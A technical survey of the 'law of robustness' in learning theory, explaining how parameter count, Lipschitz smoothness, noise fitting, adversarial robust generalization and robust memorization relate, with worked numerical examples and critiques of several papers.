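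The class also needs a Lipschitz parametrization, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the function only a little, with $|f_w(x)-f_{w'}(x)|\le J\lVert w-w'\rVert$ for all inputs $x$. Without this condition, the parameter count would not limit what the class can fit. For example, one could take a huge number of smooth functions, enough to fit any labels, and assign each one a point in the interval from 0 to 1, so that a single parameter selects the function. This model has $p=1$, but a tiny change in the parameter can select a completely different function.

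Finally, the parameters must be at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$. Without this limit, the same trick works again. We can spread the list out so that neighboring functions are a distance of 1 apart, and blend each into the next. This keeps $J$ small, but the parameter can be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke give an example that looks more like a neural network, with three layers, a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$ and one adjustable number, which may be as large as $2^{2^d}$. For up to $2^d/100$ random points on the sphere, some value of that number fits at least three quarters of the coin-flip labels. In 30 dimensions this means more than ten million points. The network's activation function is very artificial, and they do not know how to write it down explicitly, but the example shows that for three layers the law needs some limit on the weights.

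### Why the law holds

The proof has three steps. First, a fit below the noise level must correlate with the noise. Second, a smooth function chosen before seeing the data almost never does. Third, a class with few parameters contains too few different smooth functions for any of them to be likely to correlate with the noise.

Write each label as $y_i=g(x_i)+z_i$, where $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ is the best prediction and $z_i$ is the noise. Expanding the square gives

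$$\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2=\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2-\frac2n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))+\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The left side is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$. On the right, the last average is close to $\sigma^2$ and the first cannot be negative. The middle term must therefore account for the difference, so the average of $z_i(f(x_i)-g(x_i))$ is at least about $\varepsilon/2$. The noise has mean zero at every input, so the average of $z_i g(x_i)$ is close to zero. What remains is

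$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i f(x_i)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Now fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data. Subtracting its mean hardly changes the average, since the $z_i$ themselves average out to nearly zero. By isoperimetry, what is left of $f(x_i)$ is of size $L/\sqrt d$. The average of $n$ such terms, each multiplied by noise of size $\sigma$ and random sign, is typically of size $\sigma L/\sqrt{nd}$. The chance that it reaches $\varepsilon/2$ is at most about

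$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{\varepsilon^2nd}{\sigma^2L^2}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. With 10,000 examples, 100 dimensions, coin-flip labels and $L=1$, the typical size is 0.001. An exact fit has $f(x_i)=z_i$, so the average must be 1, which is a thousand standard deviations away. The probability is roughly $e^{-500{,}000}$.

A trained model is not a function fixed in advance, since training picks it after seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke handle this with a net, a finite set of parameter settings such that every function in the class is very close to one of them. If all parameter settings lie within distance $W$ of each other, about $(60WJ/\varepsilon)^p$ settings are enough. Adding up the probabilities over the net shows that the chance of any $L$-Lipschitz fit is at most about

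$$\exp\!\Big(p\log\frac{60WJ}{\varepsilon}-C\,\frac{\varepsilon^2nd}{\sigma^2L^2}\Big).$$

This is negligible unless $p\log(60WJ/\varepsilon)$ is at least comparable to the second term, and solving for $L$ gives the law. The last two assumptions enter here through $W$ and $J$, which appear only inside the logarithm and so weaken the bound only slightly while they are polynomial in $n$ and $d$. The one-parameter network above has $W$ around $2^{2^d}$, so the logarithm is of order $2^d$ and the bound is useless.

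To estimate the missing constants roughly, suppose that rounding each parameter to one of 1,000 values barely changes any function. The net then has $1000^p\approx e^{6.9p}$ members, which is enough to offset the odds of $e^{-500{,}000}$ only once $p$ exceeds about 72,000. So this argument rules out an exact fit with $L=1$ below 72,000 parameters, while the bump function achieves $L=2$ with about a million. Apart from logarithms, the ratio between these two parameter counts does not grow with $n$ or $d$, so both can fairly be described as "of order $nd$".

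The number of parameters enters the proof only through the size of the net. A weight that a convolutional network uses at many places in an image therefore counts only once. If all but $s$ of a network's $p$ weights are zero, $s\log p$ replaces $p$, so pruning a large network gains at most a logarithmic factor over starting with a small one. The same is true of distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. In a network with $D$ layers, $J$ can grow exponentially with $D$, which weakens the bound to $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. This would favor deep networks over wide ones, but Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth yields a smoother fit than the law allows at constant depth. If the product of the layers' norms stays polynomial, the factor $D$ nearly disappears.

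### Why fewer assumptions would not give a stronger law

The law is close to the best possible. The bump function stores the $d$ coordinates and the label of each training point, so it has $n(d+1)$ parameters, or 1,010,000 in the running example. That matches the number the law requires for $L$ of order 1.

To save parameters, one can project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of dimension $\tilde d<d$ and place the bumps there, at a cost of about $n\tilde d$ parameters. A projection onto a quarter of the dimensions roughly halves all distances. The bumps must then be half as wide, and so twice as steep. In general the distances shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d/d}$, and with $\tilde d=p/n$ the Lipschitz constant becomes of order

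$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\tilde d}}=\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

just as in the law. With $\tilde d=25$ in the running example, the model has about 250,000 parameters, and the bumps are about twice as steep as with a million.

This works as long as $\tilde d$ is at least of order $\log n$, because in fewer dimensions some projected points come too close together. With 10,000 parameters for 10,000 examples, $\tilde d$ would be 1. The points would all lie on a line, and the slopes would be at least in the tens of thousands, far above 10. The projection therefore matches the curve from about $n\log n$ parameters up to $nd$, but not quite down to $n$.

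### Two-layer networks and unlimited weights

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that any such network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ generic data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights are. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so $p$ is about $md$ and $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about $\sqrt{n/m}$. If the conjecture holds, a smooth fit needs about one neuron per data point, while a fit that need not be smooth takes only one per $d$ data points. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a smooth fit would need about 10,000 neurons, and a fit of any kind would need about 100.

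Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when $n$ is about as large as $d$, and for polynomial activation functions of degree $q$ when $n$ is about $d^q$. They also proved a lower bound on a quantity computed from the weights that is never smaller than $L$. As *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) points out, this does not give a lower bound on $L$ itself. For example, two identical neurons with output weights 100 and $-100$ cancel, so they add nothing to the network's slope, but they make the computed quantity large. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) then settled the conjecture for bounded weights, a case that Bubeck and Sellke's law also covers.

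The original conjecture puts no limit on the weights, and the three-layer counterexample made it unclear whether the conjecture would hold for two layers. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to one logarithmic factor for all piecewise-linear activation functions, including ReLU, $\max(0,t)$.

A net over unbounded weights would need infinitely many points, so Shmalo's proof uses the function's smoothness to bound the weights that matter. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so it puts a kink in the function along that hyperplane. The proof merges neurons that share a hyperplane. At a typical point on one neuron's kink, no other neuron has a kink, so the jump in slope equals that neuron's coefficient. A function whose slope never exceeds $L$ cannot have a jump greater than $2L$, so the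 coefficient is at most $2L$. (For data on a sphere, the bound has an extra geometric factor.) With the coefficients bounded, a finite net over the functions exists, and the rest of the proof is much the same as before. The merging also shows that only distinct kinks count, so redundant neurons provide no benefit.

In the other direction, Shmalo constructs a ReLU network with $2n$ neurons that fits well-separated high-dimensional data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Smooth activation functions have no kinks, so the argument does not apply to them. For these activations, the conjecture is still open in general for networks with two or more neurons when $d$ is larger than about $n/(m\log(nd))$, which includes the example of 100 neurons, 10,000 points and 100 dimensions.

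### Bounds for arbitrary inputs

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang prove two lower bounds on $L$ for functions that fit below the noise level, with any distribution of inputs in the unit ball. The first is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ and requires a Lipschitz parametrization and polynomially bounded weights. The factor $d$ is missing because, for an arbitrary distribution, the output of a smooth function can vary by about $L$ instead of $L/\sqrt d$. The second is of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$ and holds for every such function, regardless of its parametrization or number of parameters.

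The Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by its average squared slope, is a weaker assumption than isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke note that under this assumption their argument gives a bound of order $n\sqrt d/p$. The table compares the four bounds for an exact fit to 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions with coin-flip labels, omitting all constants and logarithms.

| Assumption on the inputs | Lower bound on $L$ | $p=10{,}000$ | $p=1{,}000{,}000$ |
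|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | 10 | 1 |
| Poincaré inequality | $n\sqrt d/p$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Inputs in the unit ball | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Inputs in the unit ball, any number of parameters | $n^{1/d}$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Wu and colleagues use the $\sqrt{n/p}$ bound to suggest that on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. A weaker lower bound leaves that possibility open but cannot show it, and the stronger law rules it out for isoperimetric inputs. Wu and colleagues also present the bound as confirming the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights, but the conjecture depends on the number of neurons, whereas the bound depends on the number of parameters. In the running example, a network with 100 neurons has about 10,000 parameters, so the conjecture gives $L$ of order 10 and the bound gives order 1.

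The $\sqrt{n/p}$ bound is weak even on its own terms. Peter proves that a class almost certainly contains no fit below the noise level, smooth or not, unless $p$ times the usual logarithm is at least about $n\varepsilon^2/1024$. The bound of Wu and colleagues has a constant of 1/32, so substituting this minimum gives a Lipschitz constant of about $\tfrac1{32}\sqrt{1024}=1$. Wherever a fit exists, then, the bound never requires a slope much above 1, and an exact fit to labels $+1$ and $-1$ in a ball of diameter 2 has a slope of at least 1 anyway.

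The $n^{1/d}$ bound grows because examples with conflicting labels get closer together as the sample gets denser, which happens extremely slowly in high dimension. For a data set the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 3.0 if $d=10$ and 1.014 if $d=784$. The constants in the full formula make the bound smaller still. With coin-flip labels, an exact fit and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a lower bound on $L$ of 0.003 in 10 dimensions and 0.001 in 784, while the simple argument about the two labels gives 1. In 10 dimensions, it would take about $10^{29}$ examples for the formula to give $L\ge1$.

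The dependence on $n$ is nevertheless correct in the worst case. Wu and colleagues show that $n$ points in the ball can be at least $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so a function with a slope of at most $2n^{1/d}$ can fit them. But the bound does not matter in practice for data sets of realistic size and dimension.

### Other losses and other kinds of data

Squared loss is convenient for the proof, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, by Das, Batra and Srivastava, extends the law to Bregman divergences, a family that includes both losses. For essentially these losses and no others, the best possible predictor is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$. "Below the noise level" can therefore be defined independently of the model class, as a training loss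 lower than the expected loss of the conditional mean. With two classes and 10% wrong labels, that threshold for cross-entropy is $-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1\approx0.325$, and a classifier with a lower cross-entropy on its training set has started to fit the noise.

For $K$ classes, the lower bound of Das and colleagues has an additional factor of $1/K$. Peter improves this factor to $1/\sqrt K$ for squared loss, so with 1,000 classes the bound shrinks by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000. If the noise is independent of the input, the factor disappears. That helps with regression, but it rarely applies to class labels, where the possible errors depend on the correct class.

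Peter also relaxes the assumptions on the data. For mixtures in which the components have different isoperimetry constants $c$, the law holds with their average instead of the largest. If 99% of the inputs come from a component with $c=1$ and 1% from one with $c=100$, the average is about 2, and the lower bound on $L$ is about seven times as high as with the largest constant. The law then also requires a mild condition on the number of examples, so that the sample contains the components in roughly the right proportions.

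His extension to log-concave inputs, whose density has a concave logarithm, allows heavier tails than isoperimetry does, such as exponential tails in independent coordinates. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ loses only a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, which improves on what Bubeck and Sellke obtained from a Poincaré inequality. But the theorem applies only if $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most $61n$. That factor is at least $\log 48\approx3.9$, so $p$ can be at most about $16n$. In 100 dimensions, this excludes the models with $nd=100n$ parameters that might have $L$ of order 1. Peter shows that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, although his counterexample requires a class whose complexity is more than $2^{28}$ times the number of examples.

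The extension to Markovian data, in which each input may depend on the one before, gives the same lower bound on $L$ as for independent data. But its conditions limit the number of parameters much more tightly, to at most one per 10,000 examples, so the theorem as stated does not cover any overparameterized model.

### What the law does not say

Under the law, a large number of parameters is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit below the noise level. As $p$ grows, the lower bound on $L$ falls, but $L$ itself need not. For example, making the bumps in the bump function ten times narrower raises the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 20 without changing the number of parameters.

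Whether a large model ends up smooth depends on its architecture and training. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who analyzed two simple kinds of model using their own measure of sensitivity. Models that combine fixed random features remained fragile however many parameters they had, but certain models in the neural tangent regime, where a wide network behaves like a linear function of its weights, became robust once $p$ reached about $nd$. Peter lists as an open problem whether any specified training algorithm reaches the Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ in the settings of his extensions.

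The result is also specific to the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke mention that there is no such tradeoff for two-layer networks if smoothness is measured by the Barron norm instead. A network can then have the smallest possible size and the smallest possible norm at once.

The law also has no term for the loss on new inputs. The bump function is as smooth as the law permits, up to a constant, and still fails on new inputs. The linear function $2x_1$ classifies them robustly with a single parameter, even when 10% of the labels are wrong. This is consistent with the law, because $2x_1$ does not fit the noise.

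## What smoothness bounds say about loss on new inputs

Attempts to extend the law of robustness to new inputs mostly use Rademacher complexity, a standard tool for bounding the difference between training loss and test loss.

### Matching random signs

Give each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$ a random sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ by coin flip. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ of functions is the best match with these signs that any member achieves, averaged over the coin flips:

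$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the function cannot change with the signs, and a class that can produce every pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s has complexity 1. For linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\lVert w\rVert\le1$, on inputs of length 1, the best $w$ points along $\sum_i s_ix_i$. This sum has a typical length of about $\sqrt n$, and dividing by $n$ gives a complexity of about $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples that is 0.01, near the low end.

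To see what random signs have to do with new inputs, draw a second sample of $n$ examples and compare a function's average loss on the two samples. Swapping the $i$-th examples flips the sign of the $i$-th difference in loss, and both arrangements are equally likely. The overall difference is therefore a sum with random signs, which can be large only if the function's losses happen to match the signs. The standard result is that, with high probability, every function in the class satisfies

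$$\text{test loss}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\text{losses})+\text{a term of order }1/\sqrt n .$$

The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it holds for the one training produces. But it is determined by the worst function in the class, which may be far worse than the trained one.

### The law as a generalization bound

Bubeck and Sellke bound the complexity of a finite class of $N$ functions that are all $L$-Lipschitz and have values between $-1$ and $1$. For isoperimetric inputs it is at most of order $\max\big(1/\sqrt n,\ L\sqrt{\log N/(nd)}\big)$. With a net over the parameters, as in the proof of the law, $\log N$ becomes $p$ times a logarithm. Leaving out logarithms and constants, they obtain

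$$|\text{clean test loss}-\text{clean training loss}|\ \lesssim\ \max\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n},\ L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\Big)$$

for any bounded loss that changes no faster than the output does. Without isoperimetry, the usual argument gives $\sqrt{p/n}$. Isoperimetry improves on this because it leaves a smooth function's outputs little variation for matching signs. With 10,000 examples, 100 dimensions, 10,000 parameters and $L=1$, the bound is of order 0.1 instead of 1.

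A function that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level has a training loss of at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ and a test loss of at least $\sigma^2$. These losses differ by at least $\varepsilon$, so $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon$. Solving for $L$ gives the law, apart from a factor of $1/\sigma$.

In this form, the law means that smooth functions from a small enough class cannot overfit. The bound weakens as $p$ grows and becomes useless around $p=nd/L^2$, where it reaches order 1. At that number of parameters, the law also stops ruling out a smooth fit to the noise. Both losses in the bound are clean, since the proof evaluates $f$ only at unaltered inputs.

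### The complexity of the robust loss

To bound the robust generalization gap in the same way, one needs the complexity of the worst-case losses. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked it out for linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The adversary's best move shifts every coordinate by $r$ against the sign of its weight, so the worst-case score for the correct label is

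$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le r} y\,(w\cdot x')\ =\ y\,(w\cdot x)-r\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most $W$, this sum can be as large as $W\sqrt d$. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst-case scores is never below that of the clean scores, and that

$$c\,rW\sqrt{\frac dn}\ \le\ \mathrm{Rad}(\text{worst-case scores})\ \le\ \mathrm{Rad}(\text{clean scores})+rW\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

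for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. If $W$ limits $\lVert w\rVert_1$ instead, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears. For neural networks with bounded weight matrices they prove a lower bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\big(\text{typical input length}+r\sqrt d\,\big).$$

The quantity $r\sqrt d$ is the Euclidean length of the largest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Against a Euclidean adversary, a linear classifier's score drops by $r\lVert w\rVert_2\le rW$, and the extra complexity is at most $rW/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The dependence on $d$ therefore comes from the norm used to measure the perturbation.

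For photographs the extra term is small. With a typical pixel value of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while $r\sqrt d$ is 1.74 at the usual radius. The second term adds about 6% to the lower bound for networks, and for linear classifiers the upper bound allows an increase of less than 10%. But Yin and colleagues cite a network with about 96% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 47% robust test accuracy. The $\sqrt d$ term alone can hardly account for a difference that large. (The true complexity for networks may be well above the lower bound.)

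Their experiment on dimension fits this reading. They shrank MNIST images to 196 pixels and, separately, enlarged them to 3,136, rescaling the values so that every image kept its Euclidean length. The robust generalization gap of linear classifiers grew with the number of pixels. However, at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius, quadrupling the number of pixels also doubles the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation relative to that of the image. In further experiments, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduced the gap for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST.

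Useful upper bounds for networks are harder to get, because even computing the worst-case loss at a single input is difficult. Yin and colleagues therefore bound a surrogate, an easily computed loss that is never smaller than the robust loss. Their bound can guarantee a low robust test error if the surrogate training loss is low, but it does not bound the robust generalization gap, as *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the bounds then available as too loose, and in many settings vacuous.

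### A robust gap that comes from fitting noise

More and colleagues set out to directly connect the law of robustness to robust generalization. They start from the lower bound on the robust generalization gap given earlier, $\sigma^2-(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}}+Lr)^2$. Suppose the noise level $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, which corresponds to flipping the sign of about 6.7% of $\pm1$ labels. An exact fit with $L=1$ then has a gap of at least $0.25-0.01=0.24$ at $r=0.1$.

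The same formula gives a guaranteed gap of 0.25 at $r=0$, where there is no adversary. The guaranteed gap is largest there and falls to 0.16 at $r=0.3$ and to 0 at $r=0.5$. The actual robust test loss never decreases as the radius grows, but the proof replaces it with its minimum, $\sigma^2$, at every radius. The bound reflects the ordinary gap between training and test loss that comes from fitting noise.

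The formula also misses robust failures with other causes. With noiseless labels, the bump function has a gap of 0.96 at $r=0.1$, but the formula guarantees only a gap of at least $-0.04$.

If the fit is not exact, the guarantee disappears at a smaller $Lr$. For example, with a noise level of 0.25 and a clean training loss of 0.16, the bound is positive only for $Lr<0.5-0.4=0.1$.

### From robust complexity to clean complexity

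The second step in the paper is more useful. For an $L$-Lipschitz function $f$, let $f^+(x)$ and $f^-(x)$ be its largest and smallest values in the Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The worst squared error in the ball always occurs at one of these extremes:

$$\max_{x'\in B_r(x)}(f(x')-y)^2=\max\big\{(f^+(x)-y)^2,\ (f^-(x)-y)^2\big\}.$$

Both $f^+$ and $f^-$ are themselves $L$-Lipschitz, because moving the center of the ball by some distance moves all its points by that distance. Every robust loss is thus the larger of two clean losses of equally smooth functions. Taking the maximum at most doubles the complexity, and squaring the error multiplies it by at most 4, since the squared loss has a slope of at most 4 when outputs and labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. More and colleagues conclude that

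$$\mathrm{Rad}(\text{robust losses})\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\text{clean losses})\ \le\ 8\,\mathrm{Rad}(L\text{-Lipschitz functions}).$$

The radius does not appear on the right-hand side, so for the class of all $L$-Lipschitz functions, robust losses are at most a constant factor more complex than clean ones. The complexity of that class is at most of order $L/n^{1/d}$. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* uses this to derive a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$ for fits below the noise level. More and colleagues find a bound of the same order when they start from robust losses.

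They then look for a sharper result by localizing, which means considering only functions with small losses. Let $\tau$ be an upper limit on the expected square of the robust loss. For inputs from a region of diameter $D$ in at least three dimensions, and a fit $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, they prove

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2r\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+2C_dDn^{-1/d}+r\sqrt\Delta},\qquad \Delta\approx\varepsilon-2C_d\Big(n^{-1/d}+\sqrt{\tau/n}\Big),$$

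where $C_d$ depends only on the dimension, $\Delta$ must be positive, and a small term for the probability of failure is left out. They interpret the result as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant, which now depends on $r$ and $\tau$. Their suggested explanation is that perturbations make no visible difference in the enormous class of all smooth functions, but do matter among the functions that training might actually reach.

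The formula does not support this explanation. The radius appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius gives a weaker bound. For a nearly exact fit with $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, the bound never exceeds $\sigma/r=5$ for any $n$, whereas the clean bound, at $r=0$, grows like $n^{1/d}$. The clean bound applies to the same functions, because their clean loss is never larger than their robust loss and so meets the same limit $\tau$. These functions must therefore be at least as steep as the clean bound requires, and the dependence on $r$ is an artifact of the proof.

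Localization also makes little difference. The squared loss is at most 4, so $\tau$ is at most 16 and $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ is at most $4/\sqrt n$. With 60,000 examples in 10 dimensions, $4/\sqrt n$ is 0.016, while the neighboring term $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.33. The bound also requires a very large sample. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, $\Delta$ is positive only if $n^{1/d}$ exceeds $8C_d$. Even if $C_d$ were 1, this would take more than $8^{10}$ examples in 10 dimensions, or about a billion.

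### No parameter count for a low robust test loss

More and colleagues note that their localized bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters, and that a parameter count would require an additional assumption such as isoperimetry. Under that assumption, their argument combines easily with Bubeck and Sellke's, although neither paper takes this step. Replacing each function in a finite class by its $f^+$ or $f^-$ leaves the functions $L$-Lipschitz and does not increase their number. The complexity bound for smooth functions therefore applies to both sets, and for Euclidean perturbations of any radius it gives

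$$|\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}|\ \lesssim\ \max\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n},\ L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\Big).$$

This bound distinguishes the two functions from the earlier example with an easily learned rule, which a bound based only on training losses and smoothness does not. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the linear function $2x_1$, which comes from a class with one parameter, has a bound of order 0.01, and its robust training and test losses are both 0.04. The bump function has about a million parameters and $L=2$, so its bound is of order 2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

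A low robust training loss ensures a low robust test loss if $p$ is well below $nd/L^2$. Adding parameters weakens this guarantee, contrary to a common reading of the law. No value of $p$ by itself makes the robust training loss low, and none of these results gives a number of parameters at which the robust test loss becomes small.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest sizes for robust models, in a comparison they call highly speculative. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke estimate $nd$ at 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. These figures depend on their assumption that a low robust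 test loss comes with a smooth fit below the noise level. Even if that assumption holds, the figures are only minimum sizes.

### How much data a smooth or robust learner can need

The number of examples can be an obstacle at any model size. Wu, Huang and Zhang prove in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that, for any learning algorithm that returns $L$-Lipschitz functions, some distribution in the $d$-dimensional unit ball keeps its expected clean test loss at least 1/4 above the noise level unless

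$$n\ \ge\ \tfrac12(4L)^d .$$

With $L=1$, this is about 524,000 examples in 10 dimensions and $2\times10^{15}$ in 26. The proof places $(4L)^d$ points at least $1/(4L)$ apart and labels them arbitrarily, with some noise. As in Prach and Lampert's construction, the training labels carry no information about the labels of the other points.

This argument applies to every learner, smooth or not. However, neighboring points with opposite labels can require a slope of up to $8L$, so an $L$-Lipschitz function might fail on such data no matter how many examples it had. Spacing the points $2/L$ apart avoids this problem, because some $L$-Lipschitz function then reaches the noise level. The required number of examples becomes $\tfrac12(L/2)^d$, which is still exponential in $d$ for $L>2$. For $L=4$, it is 512 in 10 dimensions, 34 million in 26 and $6\times10^{29}$ in 100. The same numbers apply to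 the robust test loss, because it is at least as large as the clean one, but the difficulty does not come from perturbations.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that an adversary alone can increase the number of examples needed for accurate classification. As Yin and colleagues summarize the theorem, a constant number of examples is enough to classify two separated $d$-dimensional Gaussian clouds accurately, but classifying them robustly takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples.

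A simple classifier shows how this can happen. The clouds are centered at $(1,\dots,1)$ and $(-1,\dots,-1)$ in 10,000 dimensions, and every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weight vector is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With one training example, the score for the correct class on a new input is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. However, the weights are mostly noise and average about 4 in absolute value, so an adversary who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000 and flip almost every prediction.

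With 25 examples, the noise in the weights largely averages out. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 5,800, to around 4,200, with a standard deviation of about 700. If the noise grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example is still enough for accuracy in any dimension, but the number needed for robustness grows like $\sqrt d$. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) argues that the additional examples do not need labels.

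For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Collecting 55 times as much data is expensive but conceivable, but no data set could reach the exponential sample sizes required in high dimension. Those sample sizes come from distributions with arbitrary labels, whereas the labels of the Gaussian clouds follow a rule that a linear classifier can learn.

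## How many parameters robust classification needs, on training points and on new inputs

Suppose two classes of $d$-dimensional inputs lie a fixed distance apart. A network with about $nd$ parameters can correctly label every point in a ball around each of $n$ training points. Doing the same around nearly every new input can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $d$, even when a linear classifier labels every unaltered input correctly. These results describe what a network of a given size can represent with the best possible weights, and don't show whether training finds those weights.

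As before, $2\epsilon$ is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, $r$ is the perturbation radius and $\rho=r/\epsilon$ is the robustness ratio. Labels are $\pm1$, and a prediction is correct if its sign matches the label.

### Counting labelings

A set of $m$ points has $2^m$ possible labelings. A class of classifiers shatters the set if it contains a classifier that produces each labeling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can cut off any one corner or none. They cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and the VC dimension of linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions is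 $d+1$.

A ReLU network with $p$ parameters in $H$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $Hp\log p$, and at most order $p^2$ whatever its depth. A network that can fit every labeling of $n$ points has a VC dimension of at least $n$, so it needs at least order $\sqrt n$ parameters. Kim and colleagues cite a construction by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) that reaches this minimum up to logarithmic factors.

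That is far below the $n$ parameters that solving $n$ equations seems to require. Fewer parameters are enough because the weights are very precise. The labels of 60,000 points can hold 60,000 bits of information, so a network with 245 weights has to store about 245 bits in each. The law of robustness does not cover such networks because they violate its assumptions on the parameters.

### Fitting the balls around the training points

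Li and colleagues prove that about $nd$ parameters suffice for robust memorization. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, a simplified version of their construction is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}h\big(\lVert x-x_i\rVert_\infty\big)-\tfrac12 ,$$

where $h(t)$ equals 1 up to $t=r$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $t=2\epsilon-r$, and stays there. Within $r$ of a positive training point, that point's own term is 1, so $f\ge\frac12$. Anything within $r$ of a negative training point is at least $2\epsilon-r$ from every positive one, so all terms vanish and $f=-\frac12$.

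A ReLU network can compute this function exactly. Two neurons give an absolute value, since $|a|=\max(0,a)+\max(0,-a)$. The larger of two numbers is $b+\max(0,a-b)$, and repeating this step gives the largest of $d$ coordinates. Two more neurons produce the ramp $h$. Each training point therefore needs a few times $d$ parameters, and $n$ points need a few times $nd$. For MNIST, $nd$ is about 47 million. Euclidean distance involves squares, which a ReLU network can only approximate, so the general bound has logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues state the general bound for $r<\epsilon/2$. That covers the usual radius on CIFAR-10, where $\rho$ is about 0.29, but not the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 on MNIST, where $\rho$ is about 0.8. The simplified $\ell_\infty$ version above works for any $r<\epsilon$.

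The matching question is how few parameters are enough for robust memorization. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove that a model class needs a VC dimension of at least order $nd$ to fit any labels throughout balls of radius $r$ around any $n$ points more than $2r$ apart. An ordinary fit needs a VC dimension of only about $n$.

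The proof uses $n/2$ tiny clusters placed far from each other. Each cluster has $d$ points, one a tiny step from the cluster's center along each coordinate axis. For any labeling of these points, some hyperplane through the center separates the positive ones from the negative ones. Because the cluster is tiny compared with $r$, a ball of radius $r$ on one side of the hyperplane can hold all the positive points, and another on the other side can hold all the negative ones. The centers of these balls, two per cluster and $n$ in total, serve as the training points. A classifier that is correct throughout the balls gives all $nd/2$ cluster points their chosen labels, so the class shatters these points.

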